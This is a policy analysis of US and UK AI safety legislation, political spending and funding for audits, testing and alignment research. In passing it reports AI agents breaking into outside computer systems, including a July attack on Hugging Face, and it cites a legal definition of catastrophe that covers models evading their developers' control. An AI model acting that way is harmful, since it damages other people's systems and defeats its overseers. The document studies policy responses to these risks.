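SB 53 also covers only large models. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 calculations and places most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom had criticised the same kind of size threshold a year before he signed the law, although a state department must review SB 53's definitions every year.

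The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

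Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks, and then follow it. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek civil penalties.

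Suppose a company's tests suggest that its new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. SB 1047 would have made it illegal to release the model if the risk was unreasonable, and would have required an outside auditor to check the company's compliance. SB 53 requires the company to follow its own framework. If that framework allows release with a filter for dangerous questions, the company can add the filter, publish its summary and release the model. The state can penalise the company for breaking its own rules or misleading the public, but not for choosing weak rules, because, according to another California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards".

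Advocates of stricter rules saw this as a serious weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations.

### Why the second bill succeeded

The public argument did shift. The California Governor's Office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as a way to build trust and keep the state ahead in AI, and does not mention catastrophe. In a letter quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*, more than 20 technology and youth-safety groups had told Newsom that if similar rules had existed when social media began, "our children could be living in a safer, healthier world". The letter's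 co-benefit framing is unusual because the law is about incidents that kill or injure more than 50 people and does little about what children see on their phones.

But SB 53's text still described the problem as catastrophe, and Newsom had accepted that argument when he vetoed SB 1047, so he did not need a new reason to act. Economic Security Project's *Governor Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing California as Global Leader* (2025) listed CalCompute, the promised public computing program, first among the law's achievements, but SB 1047 had also included it.

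SB 53 changed the duties much more than the reasons for them. It dropped the compulsory audits, the ban on risky releases, the regulatory board and the rules for companies that rent out computers. According to its findings, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them much of the law turned an existing practice into an obligation. But legislators also broadened the definition of a catastrophe, lowering the threshold to 50 deaths from the 100 in an earlier version described by the California Assembly.

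KQED reports that business and industry representatives opposed even the lighter bill, SB 53. GovTech's *Newsom Signs Hot-Button AI Frontier Bill* reports that some of the largest technology companies spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it. Anthropic, however, endorsed the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed the earlier SB 1047.

The lighter burden therefore explains Newsom's change of mind better than the new framing does, but other things had changed too. After the veto he asked a group of experts for a report, and SB 53 followed its recommendations, which gave him a defence he had lacked in 2024. Congress had also gone another year without passing a law. The legislature's view hardly changed. State senators approved the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same margin as for the stricter SB 1047, which only Newsom's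 veto had stopped.

### New York and a second California law

New York's RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and others, also moved towards disclosure. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's signature, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, called it similar to the final version of SB 53. New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill before signing it, which gives companies one more chance to argue for lighter duties. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

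In 2026 Newsom signed another California bill, SB 813, which creates a framework for independently assessing the safety risks of AI systems. This partly restores the outside scrutiny that SB 53 had dropped, but it falls short of the annual audits that SB 1047 would have required of every developer it covered. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, openly argued for it by warning of catastrophe. According to his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he said that people had learned "just this week" that the most powerful systems "pose real threats to humanity". At least in California, such a warning did not prevent the governor from signing the bill.

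### Laws about nearer harms

California has passed many more AI laws about present harms than about catastrophe. Newsom approved 17 laws on generative AI in the 30 days around his veto of SB 1047, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025). It cites an industry-friendly think tank that described them as mainly about deepfakes and digital copies of people's likeness. In his veto message, Newsom contrasted such laws, aimed at "specific, known risks", with SB 1047.

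This is weaker support for arguing from everyday harms than it looks, because the burden on developers changed along with the framing. A rule against faking an actor's voice burdens a frontier developer far less than an annual audit and a possible ban on its main product. Framing and burden also changed together when climate advocates moved from carbon prices to subsidies.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision from the budget law that was meant to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who proposed the removal, stressed the need to protect children and musicians. A later AI Policy Institute poll also found low public support for such a bar. Senators only had to agree that states should keep a power they already had, so the vote does not show that 99 of them wanted strict AI rules.

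### What members of Congress have proposed

The federal safety bills rely much more openly on the danger of catastrophe, and none had become law by mid-November 2026. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a review by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the main ones.

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June 2026, has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. It would require independent audits, incident reports and continuing safety assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's duties are closer to those in SB 1047 than to those in SB 53.

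The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Republican John Kennedy planned a similar measure in the Senate.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes much further. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then need the department's approval before releasing it to the public. Bernie Sanders, the bill's Senate sponsor, warned of an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that wants Congress to confront the danger, praised the sponsors but called for a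 "more measured approach". He accepted the warning, so his hesitation about the ban is hard to attribute to framing.

Other bills address more immediate harms. After AI agents broke into outside computer systems, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Chris Murphy proposed letting victims sue those who build or operate the agents. Democrat Mark Warner wants a retraining fund for workers who lose their jobs. Congress may also restrict exports of AI chips before the new members take office. National security arguments usually support export limits, which restrict chip makers and their foreign customers but don't require American developers to do any testing.

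The bill that has advanced furthest is about electricity and permits. Its title, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, is a clear example of co-benefit framing. The bill would change the federal permit process and direct an energy regulator to protect households from higher bills caused by data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI companies use. On 9 November 2026 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance it, though senators could still amend it before a final vote. The vote is weak evidence for the popular inference that arguments about prices win more support than arguments about extinction. Permit changes also help companies build, so the bill benefits industry as well as households, and it contains no safety test for an AI model. We can therefore infer little from its success about how a bill like the FRONTIER Act would do with a new title.

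### Forty-one votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local measures on data centres, and the results quickly became part of the argument about AI. News outlets gave different totals. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026) reported that at least 33 places voted to keep data centres out. NDTV Profit (2026) counted 43 cities that voted for restrictions, and FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counted 44 measures.

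The most detailed tally, Ballotpedia's *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), reports that voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 contests. They approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and defeated 13 that would have favoured them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), published after all 41 results were in, gives the same total.

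The figure of 33 seems to be an early count. The higher figures may reflect different rules for what counts as a measure. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), the tracker behind the count of 44, includes any question directly about data centres, even an advisory one. Voters also favoured limits in six local contests earlier in 2026, so Ballotpedia's total for the year up to 3 November is 46 of 47. Three more votes were due in December.

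Only five of the 27 approved measures banned data centres completely. Another twelve were partial bans, some covering only large facilities, and three towns in Maine adopted six-month pauses. In Grove City, Ohio, a project will now need voters' approval if it covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts or uses more than half a million gallons of water a day.

Washington State's voters had kept the existing policy in all three of their votes on carbon pricing, which made it hard to tell whether they had firm views on the policy or were wary of change. The data-centre votes are easier to interpret. People voted yes to limits in some places and no to development in others, which a habit of rejecting ballot measures would not explain, but a wish to keep their own town as it is would. More than half of the measures began as citizens' petitions, which probably appear where opposition is already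 strong, so the 41 places are a poor sample of the country.

### What people had against data centres

Explanations of the result often cite utility bills and noise. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, said in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) that people brought up utility bills and data centres almost every time he asked about their problems. Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* also attributes the result to rising bills, noise and other local effects.

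The order was different in a national survey in August 2026, when researchers asked 1,000 adults to explain their opposition in their own words. They describe the answers in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Environmental damage came first, at 28 percent, followed by quality of life, including noise, at 15 percent. Thirteen percent distrusted AI or its industry, and 10 percent named utility costs specifically. The categories overlap, since people who mention "energy issues" may mean their own bills. Still, local problems were a far more common reason than distrust of AI.

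Fear of AI was still relevant, though. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed a data centre in their community, while those who thought it would help society were more open to one. Disliking AI may make people quicker to dislike a local data centre.

Still, these 40 votes should not be counted as votes for AI safety law. A town that limits a data centre to 25 megawatts, the most common cap, does not require anyone to check whether a model can help make a weapon, and the company can look for a site in another town.

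### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and several winning candidates had campaigned against data centres. In one exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

Another post-election poll suggests almost the opposite. When the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan's firm asked people what had driven their votes, AI was the least-chosen option, at 1 percent, according to Buchanan, who is quoted in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

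The two results are compatible if the first poll asked about AI by itself and the second made people choose from a list of issues. A voter worried mainly about food prices could call AI a major factor in the first poll and still choose food prices in the second. The second question is closer to measuring salience, and its result is similar to The Argument's finding that few voters ranked AI among their top issues. Although AI was not the main issue deciding their votes, Buchanan's respondents named AI companies and data centres, alongside health insurers and drug companies, as industries that Democrats should crack down on.

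In the August survey, opponents of data centres favoured Democratic House candidates over Republicans by 48 percent to 25. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. That makes it more plausible that opposition to data centres influenced which candidate people favoured, but some voters may instead have adopted their candidate's view.

### What the AI industry's money bought

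Two networks of political groups, both funded largely by people in the technology industry, spent heavily on opposite sides. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules that override state laws. Public First, which has substantial backing from Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter rules.

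According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates for Congress won, though two races were still uncalled. Public First spent more than $63 million by its own count, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Leading the Future's higher success rate (85 percent, against 59 percent for Public First) mostly reflects its choice of candidates. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from federal records that by late October only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

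*AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites an independent tracker's lower total of $79 million for House and Senate races. The networks also spent on state races, such as the Florida governor's race, which may explain part of the difference.

Competitive races are more informative. In South Carolina, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that usually votes Republican. The largest contest was a June primary in New York, where the network spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the co-author of the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so the industry defeated Bores without electing an opponent of AI rules.

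Some of the spending may have achieved very little. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won Florida's governorship, and he then endorsed state AI regulation. Wiener will enter Congress with help from Public First. It is harder to observe whether Bores's defeat deters other legislators from writing such laws, since nobody records the bills they decide not to introduce.

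### Interests, visible costs and messages

The table compares the AI measures, as an earlier table did for climate measures. "Who pays" means the people or companies that bear the direct cost.

| Measure | Main argument | Instrument | Who pays | Outcome by mid-November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | Catastrophe | Audits, limits on release | Large developers, computer providers | Passed legislature, vetoed |
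| California's other AI laws, 2024 | Deepfakes, likeness | Various rules | Various companies and users | 17 signed |
| Bar on state AI laws, 2025 | Innovation | Limit on state powers | No company directly | Removed by Senate, 99–1 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Catastrophe, trust, innovation | Disclosure, incident reports | Frontier developers | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act | Catastrophe | Disclosure, incident reports | Frontier developers | Enacted |
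| California SB 813, 2026 | Catastrophe | Framework for outside assessments | Developers | Signed |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Catastrophe | Audits, emergency orders | Frontier developers | Pending |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 2026 | Catastrophe | Shutdown capability | AI companies | Pending |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | Catastrophe | Ban, pause, approval | Developers | Pending |
| Chip export controls, 2026 | National security | Limits on sales | Chip makers | Under discussion |
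| Data-centre and permit bill, 2026 | Energy bills, jobs | Faster permits, protection for households | Mainly data-centre operators | Advanced in Senate, 73–25 |
| Local data-centre votes, November 2026 | Environment, noise, bills | Bans, caps, pauses, zoning | Data-centre developers | 40 of 41 for limits |

Catastrophe framing has a better record with AI laws than the popular inference predicts. Three of the state measures that supporters justified partly or wholly by the risk of catastrophe became law. They are the first clear cases of such laws passing, since no climate law in the earlier table had catastrophe as its main argument. However, all three come from just two states, both governed by Democrats.

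The strength of a bill's duties fits whether it became law better than its framing does. The states enacted disclosure rules and a framework for assessments, while California's governor blocked compulsory audits and limits on release. This is what we would expect if organised companies can weaken a law more easily than they can stop it. From Olson's logic alone, we would expect the industry to have done better, since a few very rich companies bear the cost and the benefit is spread over everyone. It did worse partly because its members disagreed. Anthropic supports Public First, which campaigns for rules that Anthropic would have to obey, and this support gives the public's side the kind of money that diffuse interests usually lack.

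Visible costs help to explain the rest. SB 1047 passed the California legislature by three votes to one, more easily than carbon prices usually did, and no voter would have seen a charge for it on a household bill. In the data-centre votes, visible costs helped the restrictive side, because residents expected higher bills, as well as noise, if a project went ahead. Industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to Data Center Resistance, and lost almost everywhere. The group's name suggests that it opposes data centres, so the ratio is uncertain, but money is unlikely to have decided these votes.

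This result is consistent with Olson's logic, because residents near one site are few, live close together and each stand to lose a lot. Owners of existing data centres may also defend the limits that voters imposed. National Law Review notes that their sites will face less competition and may command higher rents.

Messaging played some part in each of these cases. The nickname "Data Center Darline" worked because it linked a distant industry to a burden people could imagine on their own street. But no two measures in the table imposed the same duties and differed only in the arguments made for them, so the size of messaging's effect is unknown.

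### Incidents and warnings

Mark Warner told the Associated Press in September 2026 that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment" (Stanciuc 2026, *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*). If he is right, the July attack on Hugging Face should have done more to advance AI legislation than any framing of it.

Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that attacks by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger, and asked for a vote on their bill to have the government evaluate AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes several new efforts by members of both parties that month.

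But Solender dates this activity to the week after current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly of existential risk, almost two months after the attack. The warnings may have moved legislators more than the attack did, or the timing may only reflect the August recess, with Congress returning after both had made the news. The warnings drew some of their force from the attack, so trying to credit only one of them may be pointless.

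Neither had produced a vote on a safety bill before the election. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before its recess, and said Congress should not "smother American innovation". Senators of both parties told the Associated Press that the bills would not advance. The attack revived the FRONTIER Act but did not inspire it, since the bill already existed. California had enacted SB 53 a year earlier without any comparable incident.

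This suggests that an expert warning can be enough to pass a light state disclosure law, but not a stricter federal law. Solender notes that the big bipartisan laws of 2021 and 2022 followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But crises don't reliably produce laws, and people tend to remember the ones that did. Congress didn't pass the carbon cap after the financial crash of 2008, for example.

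AI safety bills will face a harder test in the new Congress. Most bills still need 60 votes in the Senate, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators if all 100 vote. The data-centre and permit bill got 73 votes in its first Senate vote, and no AI safety bill has yet shown that much support.

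## What an industrial policy for AI safety would fund

An industrial policy for AI safety would begin with public money instead of a strict law. The government would pay for products that reduce the danger, such as model testing and defences against hacking, and the companies selling them would later lobby for stricter rules because those rules would bring them customers. This applies policy sequencing to AI, with safety companies in the role that clean-energy firms were meant to play in climate politics.

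### Testers and auditors

Testers try to make a model do something dangerous, such as help design a pathogen, before the public can use it. Auditors check whether the developer followed its own safety procedures. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models for the government. It received a further £120 million in October 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

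The US Commerce Department has a similar testing centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a committee approved Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the centre in law. The bill would give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

Private firms could sell audits too. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 500 companies in the British market for "AI assurance", which means checking that an AI system works as intended. The market employs about 12,500 people and added £1 billion to the economy in 2024. These figures cover much more than frontier models, and independent firms make up only a small part of the market. The government set aside £11 million for new ways of checking highly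 capable systems.

### Alignment research

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and stay under human control. It overlaps with interpretability research, which tries to explain how a model reaches its answers. Universities and non-profits would do much of this work, though start-ups could sell some of it.

The largest public example is the Alignment Project, which the AI Security Institute launched in July 2025 with governments, charities and companies. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* puts the total at £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants. One winner was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. It is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, in language that people can read. Researchers could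 also use £5 million of computing time from Amazon, according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

The AI Security Institute first promised another round for summer 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* later called a similar programme "unlikely" that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A start-up can't easily hire researchers with money from a fund that may not return, and an industry that can't plan ahead will be slow to form a lobby.

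### Secure data centres and verifiable chips

A developer stores a trained model as a large file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can run the model without its safeguards. *The Launch Sequence* (2025), a collection of proposals from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), proposes a "sprint" towards data centres that could withstand attacks by foreign governments. Security firms and data-centre builders would sell the equipment and services.

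The collection also proposes hardware that can verify how people use AI chips. Such hardware might prove which country a chip is in, or that its owner is not training a model above some size, without revealing the owner's data. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns on AI safety, wants the government to require location checks on advanced chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress were pressing for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Chips that report their location would make such controls easier to enforce.

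Chip makers would have to build this product, but they lose sales when export controls tighten. So they are unlikely to campaign for rules that require it, even if the government pays for the engineering.

### Defence against hacking and disease

Some products protect people from dangerous AI without changing the AI. The Launch Sequence proposes using AI to rewrite critical open-source software to remove a common class of security flaws. It also proposes collecting genetic data from many samples so that AI can spot new pathogens early.

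Britain has put more money into defence than into testing models. HM Treasury's October package included:

- £165 million for biosecurity, of which £100 million is for a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats
- £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in the computer systems of critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", including a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies.

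OpenAI and Anthropic will give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for their models, twice what the government is spending on it. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and they make the laboratory a user of both companies' products. Reid (2026) reports in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* that Matt Clifford of Anthropic, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, praised the plan.

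### Public computing and help for workers

Academic researchers often cannot afford the computers they need to study large models. CalCompute, the public computing cluster that California promised in SB 53, could rent or buy machines for them. But even the group planning it would form only once legislators voted money for it, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. They had not done so by spring 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which was lobbying for the money. The planning group's plan, including the cost, is due by 1 January 2027.

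Senator Mark Warner's proposed retraining fund is the most developed American plan for workers. His office's *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026) proposes paying for it by suspending "bonus depreciation" on the contents of AI data centres for five years. Bonus depreciation lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it buys it.

If a company buys $1 billion of servers, deducting the full amount immediately saves it $210 million that year at the 21 percent corporate tax rate. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves it $42 million a year instead. The government then collects $168 million more in the first year but $42 million less in each of the next four, so the total tax is the same. The fund would largely be spending revenue that the government would otherwise have collected later.

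The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026) would pay for training accounts, tuition and grants to employers that keep or redeploy staff. Workers would not have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. Colleges, training companies and employers would gain, and labour representatives would hold a third of the appointed seats on the fund's board. Retraining does not make AI models safer, so the only reason to include it in a safety programme is to win allies.

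Technology companies have supported a commission to study how AI affects work. Senator Warner's office (2026) quotes Microsoft's endorsement, and FedScoop lists Google, IBM and Workday as backers. A study costs these companies almost nothing, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept losing a tax break.

### How the sums compare

The table converts pounds at $1.34, the October 2026 rate. The amounts cover different periods, so only the large differences mean much.

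| Money | Amount in dollars |
|---|---|
| British fund for new assurance methods | $15 million |
| Alignment Project, first round | $36 million |
| US testing centre, proposed | $100 million a year |
| Extra money for the AI Security Institute | $161 million |
| British biosecurity programme | $221 million |
| US pledge for AI in scientific research | $5 billion |

The U.S. has pledged $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research (Kovac, 2026), which is fifty times the testing centre's proposed annual budget. Kovac also reports that overall federal research funding will fall in 2027.

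Frontier developers work with much larger sums. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, nearly three times the Alignment Project's first round. The two political networks that fought over AI rules in the 2026 elections together spent at least $117 million. Even a developer at SB 53's revenue threshold takes in $500 million a year. Public grants the size of the Alignment Project's can support a research field, but they are too small to change what developers choose to build.

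### Substitutes and complements

Two goods are substitutes if people buy less of one when the other becomes cheaper, and complements if they buy more. Solar power and coal are substitutes. If a country uses 100 units of electricity and a subsidy raises solar power from 10 units to 30, other sources fall from 90 units to about 70. Safety research is more like a complement to AI, because a hospital that distrusts an AI system may buy it once researchers have made it reliable.

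The British government counts faster AI adoption as a benefit of safety work. When it launched the Alignment Project, it said that solving alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption". DSIT, the technology ministry, used a similar argument for an earlier set of safety grants. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) lists the £11 million assurance fund under "Support for AI diffusion in firms". The Launch Sequence's plan for verifiable chips is titled "Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification".

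Suppose companies run 1,000 AI systems, each with a 2 percent chance of causing a serious accident in a year. They should expect 20 accidents. If safety research halves the chance and nothing else changes, they should expect 10. But if the research makes companies trust AI enough to run 3,000 systems, they should expect 30, which is more than the original 20. If they would have run 3,000 systems anyway, the research prevents 30 of the 60 accidents they would otherwise expect. Whether safety research lowers the total danger therefore depends on how much of the growth in AI use the research causes, which is very hard to observe.

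This problem is smaller for some products. Better pathogen detection, for example, protects people from any AI model, including one whose developer ignores safety, and gives companies little extra reason to buy AI. IFP argues that safety researchers have paid too little attention to defences of this kind, which are designed on the assumption that dangerous capabilities will spread. In *Preparing for Launch*, the collection's foreword, Fist, Burga and Hwang argue that the United States should speed up both beneficial and defensive technology. They want defences to arrive in time, so the fact that subsidies displace nothing doesn't weaken their argument.

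Subsidies may not do for AI what they did for electricity, because funding alignment research does not take a dangerous model off the market the way cheap solar power can close a coal plant. Some of the money may also go to recipients who would have done the research anyway. DSIT tried to limit this in its earlier grants by favouring ideas that would not go ahead without support.

### Creating demand through audits and liability

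One reply is that a law can supply the missing pressure by making unsafe models more expensive, much as a carbon price does with coal. The law could require developers to pass an audit before releasing a model, or to pay for the harm it does.

Suppose an audit costs $3 million and lowers the yearly chance that a developer's AI agents do $500 million of damage to other companies from 4 percent to 2 percent. The audit reduces the expected damage by $10 million. Without liability, the developer has little financial reason to buy the audit, because it pays and the other companies benefit. Under full liability, spending $3 million would reduce the developer's own expected liability by $10 million. Unlike compulsory audits, liability works worst for the largest disasters, because a bankrupt company can't pay and a court can't compensate people after an extinction.

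Several federal bills would create demand of this kind, including the FRONTIER Act, through its audits, and Hawley and Murphy's liability bill. Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would also let people sue over hacking by AI agents, according to Crowell & Moring. Warner has proposed that the National Security Agency lead compulsory tests of frontier models before their release, which would give the work to a government agency instead of private firms. His SAFE AI Act would use the government's buying power for a narrower purpose, letting federal agencies buy only models that tests have shown cannot generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

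Britain has relied on milder methods. DSIT planned a website to make companies more aware of assurance, and Out-Law News reports that the government intended to build a self-assessment tool into its purchasing rules. The trade body techUK says in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) that investors and insurers have also begun to ask for evidence of assurance. Some of techUK's members sell assurance, so it has reason to describe demand as strong.

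However, the reply reverses the order that sequencing recommends. If auditors of frontier models have few customers until a law requires audits, they will be too few and too poor to help pass it. Solar companies didn't have this problem because they could sell electricity without a carbon price.

Subsidies might still make a law workable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules because the blueprint omits the preparations that its audits and risk evaluations depend on. Public money can pay for training auditors and developing tests before a legislature votes. Opponents could then no longer object that nobody can do the work, though this is a smaller political gain than a new lobby.

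### What safety companies would lobby for

A solar company sells more panels if the government raises the required share of renewable power from 20 to 40 percent. Auditors, by contrast, have a clear interest in more audits but not in tougher ones, because they can charge for an audit whether the standard is strict or lax, and a client that fears failing may hire a more lenient firm. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky mortgage investments also paid to have them rated.

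The quality of AI assurance is already a concern in Britain. The government's roadmap says that buyers cannot easily judge existing certificates in the field, and it cites a report suggesting that up to 38 percent of tools for governing AI may use measures that could cause harm.

A consortium launched in June 2026 is meant to raise standards among auditors. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs it, and its first tasks include writing a voluntary code of ethics and listing the skills auditors need. techUK leads its industry group, which represents the companies "building, buying and deploying AI". Auditors need these companies' help to learn what information they can obtain, but the arrangement also lets the companies influence the standards for the auditors who will check them.

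Auditors sometimes benefit from strict rules. Those who have passed a difficult exam may want the law to require it, because that keeps out cheaper competitors. A regulator could also choose each developer's auditor, so that developers couldn't shop around for a lenient one.

Government testers don't depend on clients, but they need political support. The US testing centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report that the administration plans to move three of the centre's senior officials closer to the president's advisers. That could give the testers more influence, or make it harder for them to publish a result that embarrasses the White House.

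Industry has begun to lobby for safety spending. The trade body techUK says in *Budget Bytes* that it had asked for more money for the AI Security Institute, and calls the increase a "welcome win". The UC CalCompute Coalition wants California to fund its computing cluster. Both requests fit the first stage of sequencing, but they are for public money and would not put a new duty on frontier developers.

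### Competitiveness and speed

Industrial-policy framing suited clean energy because a country that wants to lead in solar power builds more of it, which usually cuts emissions. In AI, the same ambition leads a country to try to build more capable models sooner. Obernolte has long argued that federal AI standards would help America stay ahead, but legislators who accept that argument may reject any standard that delays a model's release.

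British ministers presented their October package as a way to support growth and British companies as well as to protect the public. It put another £60 million into a fund that invests in British AI companies. But techUK calculates that security received more than £415 million of the roughly £700 million package, compared with £140 million for building up domestic AI. An argument about national strength can therefore raise a good deal of money for security, but it is less suited to winning rules that slow developers down.

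Warner's plan for workers shows the difficulty. His office says the purpose of the fund "is not to slow innovation or discourage AI adoption", and the bill stresses that it does not tax the use of AI directly. These assurances may win votes for retraining, but a senator who has given them will find it harder to argue later that a developer should wait six months before releasing a model.

The two aims overlap most in security against theft. A data centre that keeps out foreign spies protects an American company's lead and keeps a dangerous model away from people who would remove its safeguards. The CAIS Action Fund uses this overlap by presenting chip controls as part of a programme for nonproliferation, deterrence and competitiveness.

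### Who gains and who pays: compulsory audits

A hypothetical law requires ten frontier developers to pass an independent audit every year, and a public programme trains auditors. Each audit takes 20 auditors a full year at $300,000 per auditor, so the fee is $6 million. The developer also spends $2 million on its own staff's time. The country needs 200 auditors but has only 50, and training each of the other 150 costs $60,000. These figures are invented, but the shortage is realistic, since British assurance firms already struggle to find people who understand machine learning, law and technical standards.

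| | Training only | Audit law only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | Pay $9 million once | Pay nothing for training | Pay $9 million once |
| Developers | Pay nothing, and can hire the trainees | Compete for too few auditors | Pay $8 million each a year |
| Audit firms | Gain few new clients | Earn $15 million a year, more if fees rise | Earn $60 million a year |
| The public | Gains little | Gets two full audits out of ten | Gets ten full audits |

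Training alone would mostly supply developers with skilled staff, who might work on safety or on making products easier to sell. An audit law alone would leave eight developers without a full audit, and the industry could cite the delays as a reason for repeal. Together the two policies would work, without adding a charge to household bills.

The cost would be a heavier burden for smaller developers. Eight million dollars is 1.6 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in annual revenue, but 0.04 percent for one with $20 billion. The largest companies might accept audits partly because smaller competitors would find them harder to afford. These large companies could also easily pay for the training, at $900,000 each. The case for public money is that training has to start before the law exists, when the government has no power to charge companies for it.

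The largest developers would fight giving auditors the power to stop a release. If a new model would bring in $200 million a month, a one-month delay would cost its developer 25 times as much as the yearly audit. The auditor earns the same $6 million with or without that power, so audit firms could give it up in negotiations without losing income, even though it is the part of the law most likely to prevent a disaster.

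Once the audits were in force, audit firms would at least have good reason to oppose repeal, because they would earn fees every year. Battery makers, which kept much of their tax credit in 2025, had a similar stake in theirs. But the audit firms would have the same reason to defend the audits even if no developer ever failed one.
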